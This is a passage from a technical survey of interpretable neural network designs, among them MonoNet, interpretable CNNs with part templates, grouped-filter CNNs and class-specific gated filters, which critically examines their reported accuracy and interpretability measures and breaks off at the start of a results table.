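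A rising score doesn't always mean a rising probability either. Networks with several classes usually convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability depend on all the scores. Suppose two classes have equal scores, and raising a unit adds 1 to the first score and 3 to the second. The first class's probability falls from 50% to 12%, even though its score rose. This problem doesn't arise with only one output, as in the first experiments.

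### Accuracy

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared MonoNet with decision trees and risk-slim on five small yes-or-no prediction tasks. Risk-slim learns a points system simple enough to add up by hand. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the MonoNet figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Dataset | risk-slim | Decision tree | MonoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 ± 0.2 |
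| Mammography | 53.6 | 76.3 | 71.7 ± 7.7 |
| Mushroom | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.0 ± 0.7 |
| Breast cancer | 84.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 ± 2.2 |
| Bank | 61.3 | 57.5 | 63.1 ± 1.4 |

MonoNet did about as well as the two simpler methods overall. The table doesn't show how much the constraint reduced accuracy, because it doesn't include a network with the same layers and unrestricted weights.

A journal version by Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023), also called *MonoNet*, added larger problems. One was to sort 81,075 immune cells into 20 types from the amounts of 13 surface proteins, called markers. MonoNet reached 90.2%, compared with 88.9% for a decision tree limited to five levels. A tree without that limit reached 99.6%, but it had 17 levels and was hard to follow. The team concedes that on simple tabular data MonoNet may not be worth the extra effort of interpreting it.

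The team described MonoNet's accuracy on six sets of small medical images as similar to that of ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks. This holds for skin lesions, where MonoNet scored 73.3% against 73.5% for the 18-layer ResNet. But it scored 83.6% against 90.7% on colorectal tissue, and 79.5% against 93.5% on images of abdominal organs. These gaps don't isolate the constraint's effect on accuracy, because this version of MonoNet had only one convolutional layer and the ResNet figures came from earlier work by another team.

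### What the hidden units represent

The main objection to MonoNet is that a reader can know the direction of a unit's effect without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose a network's cat score is p + q, where p measures evidence of a head and q measures evidence of legs. The interpretable layer could contain the units p and q, or it could contain p + q/2 and q/2, which add up to the same score. Both versions are monotone, but in the second, one unit responds to both heads and legs. The monotonicity constraint doesn't favor the version with separate concepts.

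Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept that monotone features alone don't make a model fully interpretable, so they study the units after training. They rank the training examples by a unit's activation and look for the inputs that differ most between the top and bottom of the ranking. In the income data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, one unit was high for women who had never married and low for married men. Raising this unit's activation lowers the predicted chance of a high income.

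This reading is a plausible summary of the model, and the points system from risk-slim also favoured married people. But the unit mixes sex with marital status, so its direction doesn't show how much each contributes. Marital status also separated the top from the bottom of the ranking for the other two units. So all three units may change if someone marries, but the guarantee only covers a change in one unit while the others stay fixed. If the three changes push the output in different directions, the signs alone don't show which way it will move.

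Nguyen and colleagues later presented the design as a compromise between interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretation. Only the unconstrained layers need post-hoc methods, and the team expects the resulting explanations to be more faithful than explanations of a whole network.

The team illustrated this with the fourth of eight units in the cell network. The 20% of cells that activated it most and the 20% that activated it least differed most in the markers CD3, CD45RA, CD19 and CD38. Shapley values, which divide a unit's activation among its inputs, gave the same four markers. A method for inferring causes from statistical dependence selected CD3, CD33 and CD19. The unit's activation tends to be higher when CD19 and CD38 are higher, and the score for immature B cells rises with that activation. The team concluded that the model identifies immature B cells by high CD19 and CD38,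 which agrees with known biology.

The agreement between methods is some evidence that these markers affect the unit. It is weaker evidence that the unit has a single meaning, because the distribution of CD19 among the most activating cells had two peaks, with some cells having much less CD19 than others. The directions are also less specific than they look. Each type's β is either positive or negative, so at least ten of the twenty types must match one another in direction for each of the eight units, provided that none of the multipliers is zero.

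The team also used 1/(αᵢβⱼ) to measure the strength of each link. This has the right sign, but the score responds more to the unit when the product αᵢβⱼ is larger, so a large value of 1/(αᵢβⱼ) would tend to indicate a weak link. Even αᵢβⱼ would only partly measure a link's strength, because the slope inside the monotone layers varies from cell to cell.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the unconstrained layers did all the classifying, in which case the monotone layers would explain nothing. They clustered the cells by their activations in each layer and measured how well the clusters matched the network's predictions. The match was worst in the interpretable layer and best at the output, which suggests that the monotone layers do separate the cell types. But the network computes its prediction from the interpretable layer's eight units alone, so those units must already hold all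 the information it needs. The poor match means that the cell types don't form tidy clusters in the layer that people are supposed to read.

In slides for a talk on *Constrained Neural Networks for increased transparency*, Nguyen (2022) called the method for interpreting MonoNet somewhat roundabout. Most of the talk concerned a related design that processes inputs separately and adds up the results. He ended by asking whether such a model was really interpretable and said user studies would be needed to answer this.

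### Tracing a misread digit

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also chained two monotone blocks in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network kept the strongest activation of each filter, then connected these values monotonically to a hidden layer and that layer monotonically to the ten digits.

When the network mistook a 5 for a 3, the researchers looked for a hidden unit that raised the score for 3, then for a filter that raised that unit's activation. The filter's feature map showed which part of the image had activated it most. In an unconstrained network, they would have needed the other units' values to know whether each link raised or lowered the score for 3.

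One misread digit shows how the procedure works, but not how often it finds the true cause of an error. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also warn against testing the explanation by editing the marked part of the image. The layers between the pixels and the filter values are unconstrained, so the effect of such an edit would be unpredictable.

### Two neurons and three pairs of digits

Liu and colleagues did edit the images. They trained networks to tell two MNIST digits apart, using three pairs: 2 and 7, 8 and 3, and 7 and 1. Three convolutional layers fed two neurons, A and B, and a further hidden layer turned these into a probability for each digit. The team used the penalty and proof already described to ensure that the first digit's probability rose with A and fell with B. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the second digit's probability does the reverse.

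For an image of the first digit, the team calculated how strongly each pixel affected neuron A. They used SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the image. They removed the 5% of pixels with the largest values, about 39 of the 784 in an MNIST image. In the monotone network, the resulting image looked like the other digit, so a 2, for example, came to resemble a 7. In a network trained without the constraint, removing the top pixels made little visible difference.

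This is a more direct test of meaning than the sign of a link, because it examines what neuron A responds to in the image. But it covers only three of the 45 possible pairs of digits, with one example image shown for each. The team judged the results by eye and didn't count how often a person or the network would classify the edited images as a different digit.

All three pairs also suit the test unusually well because erasing part of the first digit can produce something like the second. An 8 contains most of a 3, and a 7 without its top bar is nearly a 1. Erasing part of a 3 can't make an 8, so the procedure could not work for neuron B on that pair.

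The comparison with the unconstrained network has another weakness. Only the constrained network ties neuron A to the first digit. In the unconstrained network, neuron A might support the second digit, or the output might depend mostly on neuron B. A fairer comparison would first find the neuron that mattered most for the first digit, or use the slope of that digit's probability.

Liu and colleagues then tested the same networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. They ran 30 steps, each changing a pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. The monotone networks were more accurate than the unconstrained ones under attacks of various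 sizes, although the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered images.

The equal accuracy on unaltered images may only mean that telling two handwritten digits apart is easy. The accuracy under attack is harder to interpret because the attack follows the network's gradients. A network with very small or uneven gradients can resist it and still be vulnerable to an attack that searches in another way, and the team reports only this attack. A neuron can also be robust without responding to anything people can name, although Liu and colleagues cite a widespread belief that interpretability and robustness go together.

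### Monotonicity as a way to separate features

*Monotonicity Regularization* uses monotonicity to shape the hidden representation itself. It applies penalties of this kind to disentangled representations and to classification. One application uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of latent numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If raising one latent number always makes an object larger, for instance, a user can control the object's size with that number.

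For classification, the method divides hidden units into one group per class and uses a penalty that encourages each class's output to rise with the units in its group. Liu and colleagues' digit network resembles a case with two classes and one neuron per group. Because the method sets directions through a penalty instead of multiplying αs and βs, it can in principle give every class its own group, though without a guarantee.

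Even perfect monotonicity wouldn't guarantee that each latent number controls a different feature. One latent number could raise both size and brightness, or two could both raise size, and every link would still be monotone. The constraint rules out only links that change direction. Krasnov and colleagues' artificial bright spots, described earlier, provide better evidence that monotonicity can help, because the team knew the true quantities and could compare the latent numbers with them.

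Gokhale makes a stronger claim for MonoCon, the design whose drop in accuracy was described earlier. The image network and the monotone attachment each output 512 numbers, and the attachment's output is the final representation. Training pulls the representations of photographs from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. Gokhale expected the attachment to discard features that move in opposite directions, because non-negative weights can't easily use them together.

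The table compares three versions on CIFAR-100. Accuracy is the share of photographs labelled correctly by a vote of their five nearest neighbours. The nearest-match rate is the share of photographs whose single nearest neighbour is in the same class. The number of dimensions is how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation in the representation.

| | No attachment | Unconstrained attachment | Monotone attachment |
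|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.75% | 78.32% | 77.01% |
| Nearest-match rate | 76.63% | 76.04% | 74.05% |
| Dimensions | 125 | 78 | 14 |
| Nearest-match rate after compression to 16 numbers | 47.62% | 58.60% | 74.24% |

The constraint reduced the representation from 78 dimensions to 14. The two attachments have the same structure, so this is good evidence that the non-negative weights caused the reduction. The constraint also lowered the nearest-match rate by about 2 points, but the monotone version lost nothing when Gokhale compressed it to 16 numbers. Another run of the monotone version, which stopped training at a different point, reached an accuracy of 77.69%. The two runs of the same design differed by 0.68 points, so the true loss in accuracy from the constraint is uncertain.

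A compact representation can still be entangled. Gokhale argues for disentanglement because the 512 outputs fall into groups, with strong correlations within each group and weak ones between groups. He interprets these groups as higher-level concepts. But many outputs that rise and fall together are closer to one concept spread over many units, which is also a form of entanglement. He did not compare the groups with labelled concepts, so it is unknown whether any of them corresponds to something like fur or wheels.

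Some of the correlation may come directly from the non-negative weights. If x and y are independent, x + 2y and 3x + y are positively correlated, because both rise with x and y. With weights of either sign, the correlation could be positive, negative or zero. The input features of Gokhale's monotone network aren't independent, so this can't explain the whole pattern. But he found that the network's outputs already formed simple blocks at the start of the main training, when they varied in only about two dimensions.

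## The interpretable CNN: a loss that ties each filter to one object part

A monotone link shows whether a hidden unit raises or lowers the output, but not what the unit responds to. Zhang and colleagues tried to control what units respond to with their interpretable CNN, which adds a loss for each filter in its last convolutional layers. The loss pushes the filter to respond to one part of one object category, such as the head of a cat.

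### A template for every location

The method starts from a description of the ideal feature map. If a photograph contains the filter's part, the map should have one compact bright patch at the part's location. The part can appear anywhere, so an n × n map needs n² templates, one for each position μ. At a distance of d from μ, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value is

τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1), with τ = 0.5/n².

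The value is τ at μ, falls to zero at a distance of n/4 and stays at −τ from n/2 onwards. A further template, the negative template, is −τ everywhere and represents photographs in which the part doesn't appear.

For a 3 × 3 map, the template for the centre looks like this, in multiples of τ:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | −⅓ | −1 |
| Middle | −⅓ | 1 | −⅓ |
| Bottom | −1 | −⅓ | −1 |

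The fit between a map and a template is the sum, over all positions, of the activation times the template's value. A map with a single activation of 6 at the centre has a fit of 6τ with this template. A map with activations of 3 in two opposite corners has the same total activation, but its best fit with any template is 0. The template for either corner gives 3τ for the activation in its own corner and −3τ for the other. The template for the centre gives −6τ because its value is −τ at both corners.

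### From fit to loss

Zhang and colleagues turn each fit into a probability:

p(x | T) = e^(fit of map x with template T) / Z_T,

where Z_T is the sum of the same exponential over the feature maps of all training images. Before anyone looks at a map, the paper's constants make all n² + 1 templates equally likely, so each of the ten templates for a 3 × 3 map has a probability of 10%.

The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

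Loss = −Σ over T of p(T) × Σ over x of p(x | T) × log(p(x | T) / p(x)).

Mutual information measures how much a feature map reduces uncertainty about which template applies. The loss is therefore low when each map clearly matches one template.

To simplify the 3 × 3 example, suppose Z is the same for every template. The map with an activation of 6 at the centre raises the probability of the centre template only from 10% to 16%, because τ is so small. An activation of 60 raises it to 95%. With activations of 30 in opposite corners, each corner's template gets 39%. Training can therefore lower the loss by strengthening a filter's response as well as by concentrating it.

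A silent map can match the negative template because, in practice, Z differs between templates. A silent map is all zeros, so its fit with every template is 0. Z is large for each positive template, because some training images fit it very well, and small for the negative template, because no active map fits it well. Dividing by Z therefore gives the silent map a higher probability under the negative template.

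### Category entropy and spatial entropy

The loss can be rewritten as a sum of three terms:

Loss = −H(T) + H(positive or negative | X) + Σ over x of p(positive, x) × H(location | x).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. The first term depends only on the starting probabilities, so training cannot change it. The other two terms split the uncertainty about which template applies into uncertainty about whether the part is present and, if it is, where.

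The second term is low if the map shows clearly whether the photograph belongs to the filter's category, and the third is low if the map points to a single location. The map with activations of 30 in opposite corners leaves little doubt that the part is present, since the negative template has a probability of only about 1%. But its spatial entropy is high because the two locations are equally likely.

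The formula for spatial entropy is missing a minus sign. The main text's gradient formula is missing one too, although the appendix derives the gradient correctly. Anyone who implemented the formulas as printed would update the filters in the wrong direction.

A more basic gap is that spatial entropy concerns one photograph at a time, and nothing in the loss compares the parts found in different photographs. A filter that peaked at the head in one cat photograph and at a paw in the next would have low spatial entropy in both. Using the same weights for every photograph favours similar patterns, but ordinary filters also reuse their weights and still respond to both heads and legs. The experiments therefore have to show whether each filter responds to the same part across photographs.

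### The mask and the choice of category

The templates also serve as masks. For each image, the network finds the strongest activation in a filter's feature map, multiplies the map by the template for that location and sets negative values to zero. It passes only the result to the next layer. On a 14 × 14 map, the mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 positions, those within three steps of the peak. In the two-corner example, the mask keeps one corner and deletes the other.

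During training, each activation in these layers receives one gradient from the classification loss and another from the filter loss. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues calculate the filter-loss gradient from a single target template. If the photograph belongs to the filter's category, the target is the template for the peak activation, which strengthens activations near the peak and weakens those further away. For any other photograph, the target is the negative template, which weakens all activations.

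The method automatically assigns each filter to the category whose photographs produce the highest total activation on average. If a filter's total activation averages 40 for cats and 35 for dogs, it becomes a cat filter. The negative template then weakens its response to dogs, so a small early difference can grow into a clear specialisation.

The mask never uses the negative template, because the network isn't given the category of a new photograph. When a cat filter responds weakly to a picture of a sofa, the mask still passes on the filter's strongest patch, and later layers have to detect that the response is weak.

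### Overlap with labelled parts

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. In each network, they applied the loss and the mask to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer inserted above it. They trained some networks to distinguish one animal category from other images, and some to tell several categories apart.

To measure whether filters matched parts, the team adapted a score from Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues for labelling the units of a trained network. The first step is to collect a filter's activations at every position in every test image and keep the highest 0.5%. The second is to map these positions back to the image, which gives the region the filter marks. The last is to compare this region with the outline that a person drew around a part:

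overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

If the filter marks 300 pixels, the head covers 500 and the two have 150 in common, the overlap is 150/650, or 0.23. The team counted anything above 0.2 as a match, a stricter threshold than the 0.04 in Network Dissection. A filter's score for a part is the fraction of images containing that part in which the filter matches it. Its overall score, called part interpretability, is its highest score for any part.

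The table gives averages over all filters in the top layer for the six animals in the Pascal VOC Part dataset. In the last two columns, a single network classifies all six animals with a softmax output.

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, interpretable | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
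| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |

The average filter in the ordinary VGG-16 matched its best part in about half of the images that contained that part. In the interpretable version, it did so in more than three quarters. Across 24 comparisons, each of one network on one animal, the interpretable version scored lower only for VGG-S on sheep, at 0.251 compared with 0.287.

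The score shows that a filter reliably finds some part, but not that it finds only that part. If a filter's region covers a head and an equally large torso, its overlap with each is 0.5, which counts as a match for both. The filter could still get a perfect 1.0, because the score uses only the best part. The filter in the paper's opening example, which responds to both a cat's head and its legs, could also score well. The parts are also broad. For birds, the team merged the head, beak and eyes into one part and the torso, neck and wings into another.

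### Stability of location

The second score, location instability, uses landmarks such as the head instead of outlines. It takes the peak of the feature map as the filter's location, measures its distance from a landmark, and divides by the length of the image's diagonal. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, this distance should vary little from one animal to another. The score is the standard deviation of the distance across images, averaged over landmarks and filters. For each filter and landmark, it uses only the 100 images with the strongest activations.

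Distances of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 have a standard deviation of about 0.02, while distances of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.12. For VGG-16, instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096 on Pascal VOC and from 0.137 to 0.076 on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species.

This score allows a filter to respond to something without a name, such as half a head or the area where the neck joins the torso. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the original paper, points out that the score would fail for a snake, because the distance from head to tail changes as the animal moves. The score also uses only the peak, so it cannot detect a second patch elsewhere in the map.

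### Accuracy in two kinds of task

When the networks had to recognise one animal category, the interpretable versions were less accurate in all twelve comparisons of network and dataset. The smallest drop was 0.24 percentage points, for AlexNet on birds. The largest was for VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39% and the error rate more than tripled.

The interpretable versions were more accurate in all eight multi-category comparisons. With a softmax output, accuracy on the six Pascal VOC animals rose from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M, from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S, and from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16.

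The other five multi-category results are harder to interpret because those networks gave a separate yes-or-no answer for each category, and the reported accuracy is the average over all the answers. With thirty categories, a network that always answered no would be right 96.67% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored only 96.73% on that task and the interpretable version scored 97.99%, so the increase may partly reflect a poorly trained baseline.

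Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear roles early in training made the rest of training easier. That would explain the gains with several categories but not the declines with one. Reserving filters for categories may instead help only when the network has several categories to separate. The added layer could also have contributed. Neither version of the paper reports repeated runs, so the effect of random variation in training is unknown.

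### Separating the layer, the mask and the loss

The interpretable networks add a layer, the masks and the filter loss to the ordinary ones. The main tables in the original paper compare networks that differ in all three. The 2019 version adds networks with one more ordinary layer and networks with the masks but no filter loss. The table gives location instability (lower is better) in the top layer for single animals in Pascal VOC.

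| Network | Original | Extra ordinary layer | Extra layer and masks, no loss | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the masks. Adding the filter loss changed the score by at most 0.002 and made it slightly worse for VGG-16. On the bird dataset, adding just one ordinary layer lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two thirds of the way to the full design's 0.076.

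The top layer's own mask cannot change this score directly, because it leaves the peak of each map where it was. The likely cause is the mask one layer below, which reduces every map the top layer receives to a single patch.

The filter loss matters more in that lower layer. On the thirty animals of the ILSVRC Animal-Part dataset, VGG-16's instability there was 0.142 in the ordinary network, 0.136 with the masks alone and 0.118 with both the masks and the loss. The loss also made the maps more concentrated. In the 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of a filter's activation, before masking, that lay in the area the mask would keep. For VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, this share rose from 37% without the loss to 57% with it.

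Even with the loss, 43% of the activation lay outside the patch. Most of the filter pictures in both papers show maps after masking, which hides this remainder. Showing masked maps is reasonable because the next layer receives them, but the mask is partly why they look clean. A filter with several bright patches would also look fairly clean after masking.

The filter loss also made filters respond more selectively to their own category. In VGG-16 with yes-or-no outputs, the average peak activation without the loss was 40.5 on the filter's own category and 12.9 on other categories. With the loss, these values were 948.9 and 81.5. The ratio of own-category to other-category peaks rose from about 3 to 12, and it also rose in the other five comparisons. The much larger activations are consistent with the loss formula, since the loss falls when a well-placed response becomes stronger.

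The accuracy results for single animals in Pascal VOC show a different pattern.

| Network | Original | Extra layer and masks, no loss | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40% | 93.98% | 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 93.13% | 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 97.74% | 93.83% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 97.02% | 95.39% |

In AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S, accuracy dropped even without the filter loss. Adding the loss recovered part of the drop in VGG-M and VGG-S and made almost no difference in AlexNet. In VGG-16, half of the 3.27-point drop came with the masks and the extra layer, and the other half with the loss. It isn't surprising that masking lowers accuracy, because deleting most of each feature map removes information.

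Two of the most prominent results, the rise in part interpretability from 0.495 to 0.770 and the gains in multi-category accuracy, have no such control, so any of the three changes could have caused them. The masks are an obvious candidate for the rise in interpretability, because the team computed the overlap score on masked maps for the interpretable networks and on complete maps for the ordinary ones.

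### What the filters found

For the 2019 version, the team labelled the trained filters by hand. In the cat network, 56% of the labelled filters responded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. The bird network's filters were more varied, with 37% responding to the torso, 21% to the neck, 19% to the head and 12% to the wings.

The cat network shows a weakness of treating each filter separately. The filter loss has no term that discourages two filters from representing the same part, so most of a layer's filters can end up representing the face. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the network selects the most distinctive parts of an animal, but it also leaves much of the animal unexplained.

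Labelled filters make some errors easier to understand. When a network wrongly detected an animal, the team could mark the region that had wrongly activated the filter for a particular part. They also wanted to catch networks that get correct answers from irrelevant features. Their example is an earlier network that classified whether a person was wearing lipstick partly from the eyes. A filter that reliably detects eyes would reveal this dependence if its label is accurate.

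Individual filters in the interpretable network carried more information about an object's category. In a test on birds, the team classified an image as a bird whenever a single filter's peak activation exceeded a threshold, which they chose to maximize accuracy. Filters in the interpretable VGG-16 averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% in the ordinary version. However, a filter could improve on this test without responding to only one object part.

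The interpretable networks were slightly easier to fool. Compared with the ordinary networks, the average change to an image that caused a wrong answer was 20% smaller for VGG-M, 13% smaller for VGG-S and 4% smaller for VGG-16. These differences are small compared with the variation in the measurements, but they don't support the belief, which Liu and colleagues cited for their monotone digit networks, that more interpretable networks are also more robust. Zhang and colleagues think the networks became less robust because they rely on object parts and ignore textures.

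### Limits of one filter for one part

Several limits follow from the templates. Every positive template describes a compact patch, so the loss penalises a filter that covers a long tail or the whole outline of a bird. It also penalises a filter that responds to both eyes at once, although "eye" is a single concept to most people. Zhang and colleagues accept this and suggest that the left and right eyes may get separate filters. They assume that repeated patterns are usually textures. The method isn't meant to capture textures, so it doesn't suit early layers, where they dominate.

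The negative template reserves each filter for one category, so a filter that detects hooves in two kinds of animal incurs a penalty. Class-specific filters extend this idea. Zhang and colleagues assume that categories don't share parts, because a dog's eye and a cat's eye appear in different surroundings. They concede that with many categories, each would get few filters. With 512 filters in a layer and 1,000 categories, at least 488 categories would get none.

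The method also relies on each image containing one object. In a photograph of two cats, a good head detector should produce two peaks, but the loss penalises the second peak and the mask deletes it.

Both versions leave out residual networks to keep the evaluation simple. These networks add a layer's input to its output, so a feature map combines what its own filter detected with what earlier filters passed on. The 2019 version keeps the same templates and the same rule of one part per filter. It mainly adds controls and a fuller list of limitations, most of which it does not resolve.

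### Training filters in groups

*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) drops the templates. The researchers observe that a network often uses several filters together to represent one thing, so their loss divides a layer's filters into groups. It pushes filters in the same group to respond to the same region and filters in different groups to respond to different regions.

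The similarity of filters i and j is

s = ρ + 1,

where ρ is the correlation between their feature maps across all positions and training images. It is 2 if the two filters always light up together and 0 if they do exactly the opposite. The group loss is

Loss = −Σ over groups of (similarity within the group / similarity of the group to all filters).

Suppose a layer has four filters in two groups of two, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and −0.2 between them. Similarity is correlation plus 1, so each filter has a similarity of 2 to itself and 1.8 to the other filter in its group. Each group's internal similarity is therefore 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The four pairs between groups add 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the ratio of internal to total similarity is 7.6/10.8, or 0.70. The loss is minus the sum of the two groups' ratios, or −1.41. If every pair of filters had a correlation of 0.3, the ratio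 would be 0.56 and the loss −1.12.

The researcher chooses the number of groups, which was five in most of the single-category experiments, and the method assigns filters to them. After every pass through the training data, it regroups the filters with spectral clustering, a standard way to divide items by similarity. The next pass then adjusts the weights to make the new groups more distinct.

No template determines the shape of a region, so a group of filters isn't restricted to compact parts and can cover an entire bird or the sky behind it. With several categories, a second loss encourages images of the same category to activate the same groups and images of different categories to activate different ones, although a few categories may still share a group.

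Like the filter loss of the original method, the group loss doesn't compare parts across photographs. If all the filters in a group responded to the head in one image and the tail in the next, their maps would still be perfectly correlated. Grouping also deliberately spreads one concept over many units, which is a form of entanglement. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem for someone interpreting the network by requiring every filter in a group to cover nearly the whole part, so that any one of them shows what the group detects. But this doesn't satisfy the equation of Rudin and colleagues in the opening section, because no single filter carries all the signal about its concept.

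### New measures and their results

Shen and colleagues replaced the earlier scores, which they considered suitable only for compact parts. They measured a filter's inconsistency as the entropy of how its marked area is divided among labelled concepts. A filter with its whole area on heads scores 0, one with 80% on heads and 20% on torsos scores 0.50, and an even split scores 0.69.

Unlike the overlap score, this measure penalises a filter that covers two parts. But it treats the entire background as one concept, so a filter that responds to sky, grass and sofas would count as perfectly consistent. In the experiments with several categories, the only concepts are each animal as a whole and its background, so those results cannot show whether filters separate heads from legs.

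The second measure, diversity, is the share of an image's pixels that at least 20% of the filters cover. It favours the grouped design because, with five equal groups, each group contains 20% of the filters and can reach the threshold alone. A layer divided evenly among ten small parts that didn't overlap would have a diversity of zero, even though it detected twice as many things.

At equal diversity, the grouped networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and the original interpretable CNNs. The ordinary networks did little better than a baseline of randomly shuffled feature maps. On the overlap score, however, the filters of an ordinary VGG-16 matched a part about half the time, so the apparent meaning of a filter depends a lot on the measure.

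The table gives test accuracy on Pascal VOC Part, where "one animal" is the average over the six categories.

| Network and task | Ordinary | One part per filter | Groups of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one animal | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18, one animal | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121, one animal | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
| VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

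The second row shows results for ResNet-18, a residual network, which is a type the original experiments did not test. The original method lowered its accuracy by 4.47 percentage points, more than for any network in the earlier paper, while grouping lowered it by 0.87. Across all six networks tested, grouping reduced single-animal accuracy by 0.56 to 1.54 points. Grouping did not reproduce the multi-category gain. It lowered VGG-16's accuracy on six animals by 2.2 points, whereas the original method had raised it by 1.9.

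The comparison between the two methods isn't quite even. Shen and colleagues describe a modified VGG-16 with an extra normalisation step after each layer, but their ordinary and one-part accuracies for VGG-16 on Pascal VOC match the original paper's to two decimal places, so they probably reused the older figures. The grouped networks also started from ordinary networks that had already learned the task, whereas the original interpretable CNNs started with a new, untrained layer. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

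These results aren't an independent replication either, because Quanshi Zhang, the first author of both earlier papers, is the corresponding author of this one.

### Related designs since then

*PICNN* (2023) criticises both approaches because people still need post-hoc tools to find out what a filter has learned. Its method groups filters by image class, which gives each group a known label from the start but doesn't identify object parts.

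*Distributed Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2026) uses something close to the negative template. Its loss pushes the network's output towards zero for every image outside a chosen class, so that the convolutional layers keep only that class's features. This separates the class from the others but doesn't assign filters to the parts within it.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) takes the opposite approach to part labels. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes and then uses them to predict the class. Before training, the designers assign most bird attributes to one part each, out of twelve. The tail has 40 attributes, for example, and the breast has 19. The detector for each assigned attribute can use only the image features gathered for its part.

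When the training data mark the parts' locations, a further loss directs the model's attention to those locations. Annotators also recorded how sure they were of each attribute label, and the loss ignores any labels they marked as guesses. The annotations therefore fix the meaning of each part in advance, but the interpretable CNN was designed to avoid needing them.

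## Class-specific filters and the selectivity experiments

Marking object parts in thousands of photographs is slow, but every image classification dataset already has a class label for each photograph. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, used these labels to train filters that each respond to one or a few classes, and reported no loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also pushed units towards single classes, but accuracy fell in every network they tried. One combination of network and dataset appears in both papers.

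### A gate between filters and classes

In an ordinary network, most filters respond to several classes, and each class activates many filters. To reduce this overlap, Liang and colleagues add a table of gates after the last convolutional layer, with a row for each class, a column for each filter, and values between 0 and 1. During part of the training, the network multiplies each filter's feature map by the gate for that filter and the image's true class, then uses the result to classify the image.

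An invented table with three classes and three filters shows how this works.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

For a photograph of a car, the gates block filter 1, let filter 2 through in full and reduce filter 3 to a fifth of its strength.

Ideally, each column would have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so that every filter belonged to one class. The team relaxed this for two reasons. Classes such as cars and trucks often share features, and gradient descent can't adjust gates that must be exactly 0 or 1. In the relaxed version, the largest gate in each column has to be 1, and the others can take any value from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

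standard loss + λ₁ × gated loss + λ₂ × penalty on the gates.

The first two terms are the classification losses without and with the gates. The penalty is zero until the sum of all the gates exceeds a limit g, and it grows with the excess. The gates in the table add up to 3.8, so they are penalized if g is 3 but not if g is 4. The sum is always at least the number of filters, because every column contains a 1. Setting g to the number of filters therefore pushes each filter towards a single class, and a higher limit lets classes share filters.

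The gated loss can't make filters class-specific on its own, because the gates reveal the true class to the later layers. Suppose filters A and B respond equally to every photograph, and the gates let only A through for cats and only B through for dogs. The later layers could then classify every photograph perfectly based on which filter got through. Without the gates, they would receive the same two activations for cats and dogs and couldn't distinguish them. The simplest way to do well both with and without gates is for A to respond mainly to cats and B mainly to dogs. Only the standard path, which has no gates, works on a new photograph, because the gates depend on the true class, which is unknown.

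Liang and colleagues alternate between training on the standard path and the gated path. They don't train on both at once because the gates block most filters, which makes the gated path's gradients much weaker than the standard path's. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one training pass in three used the gates. Accuracy fluctuated at first but ended slightly higher than when they trained on both paths together.

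### Accuracy with class-specific filters

The table compares networks from standard and gated training on three datasets. The gates play no part in these tests.

| Dataset | Network | Classes | Filters in last layer | Standard | Gated |
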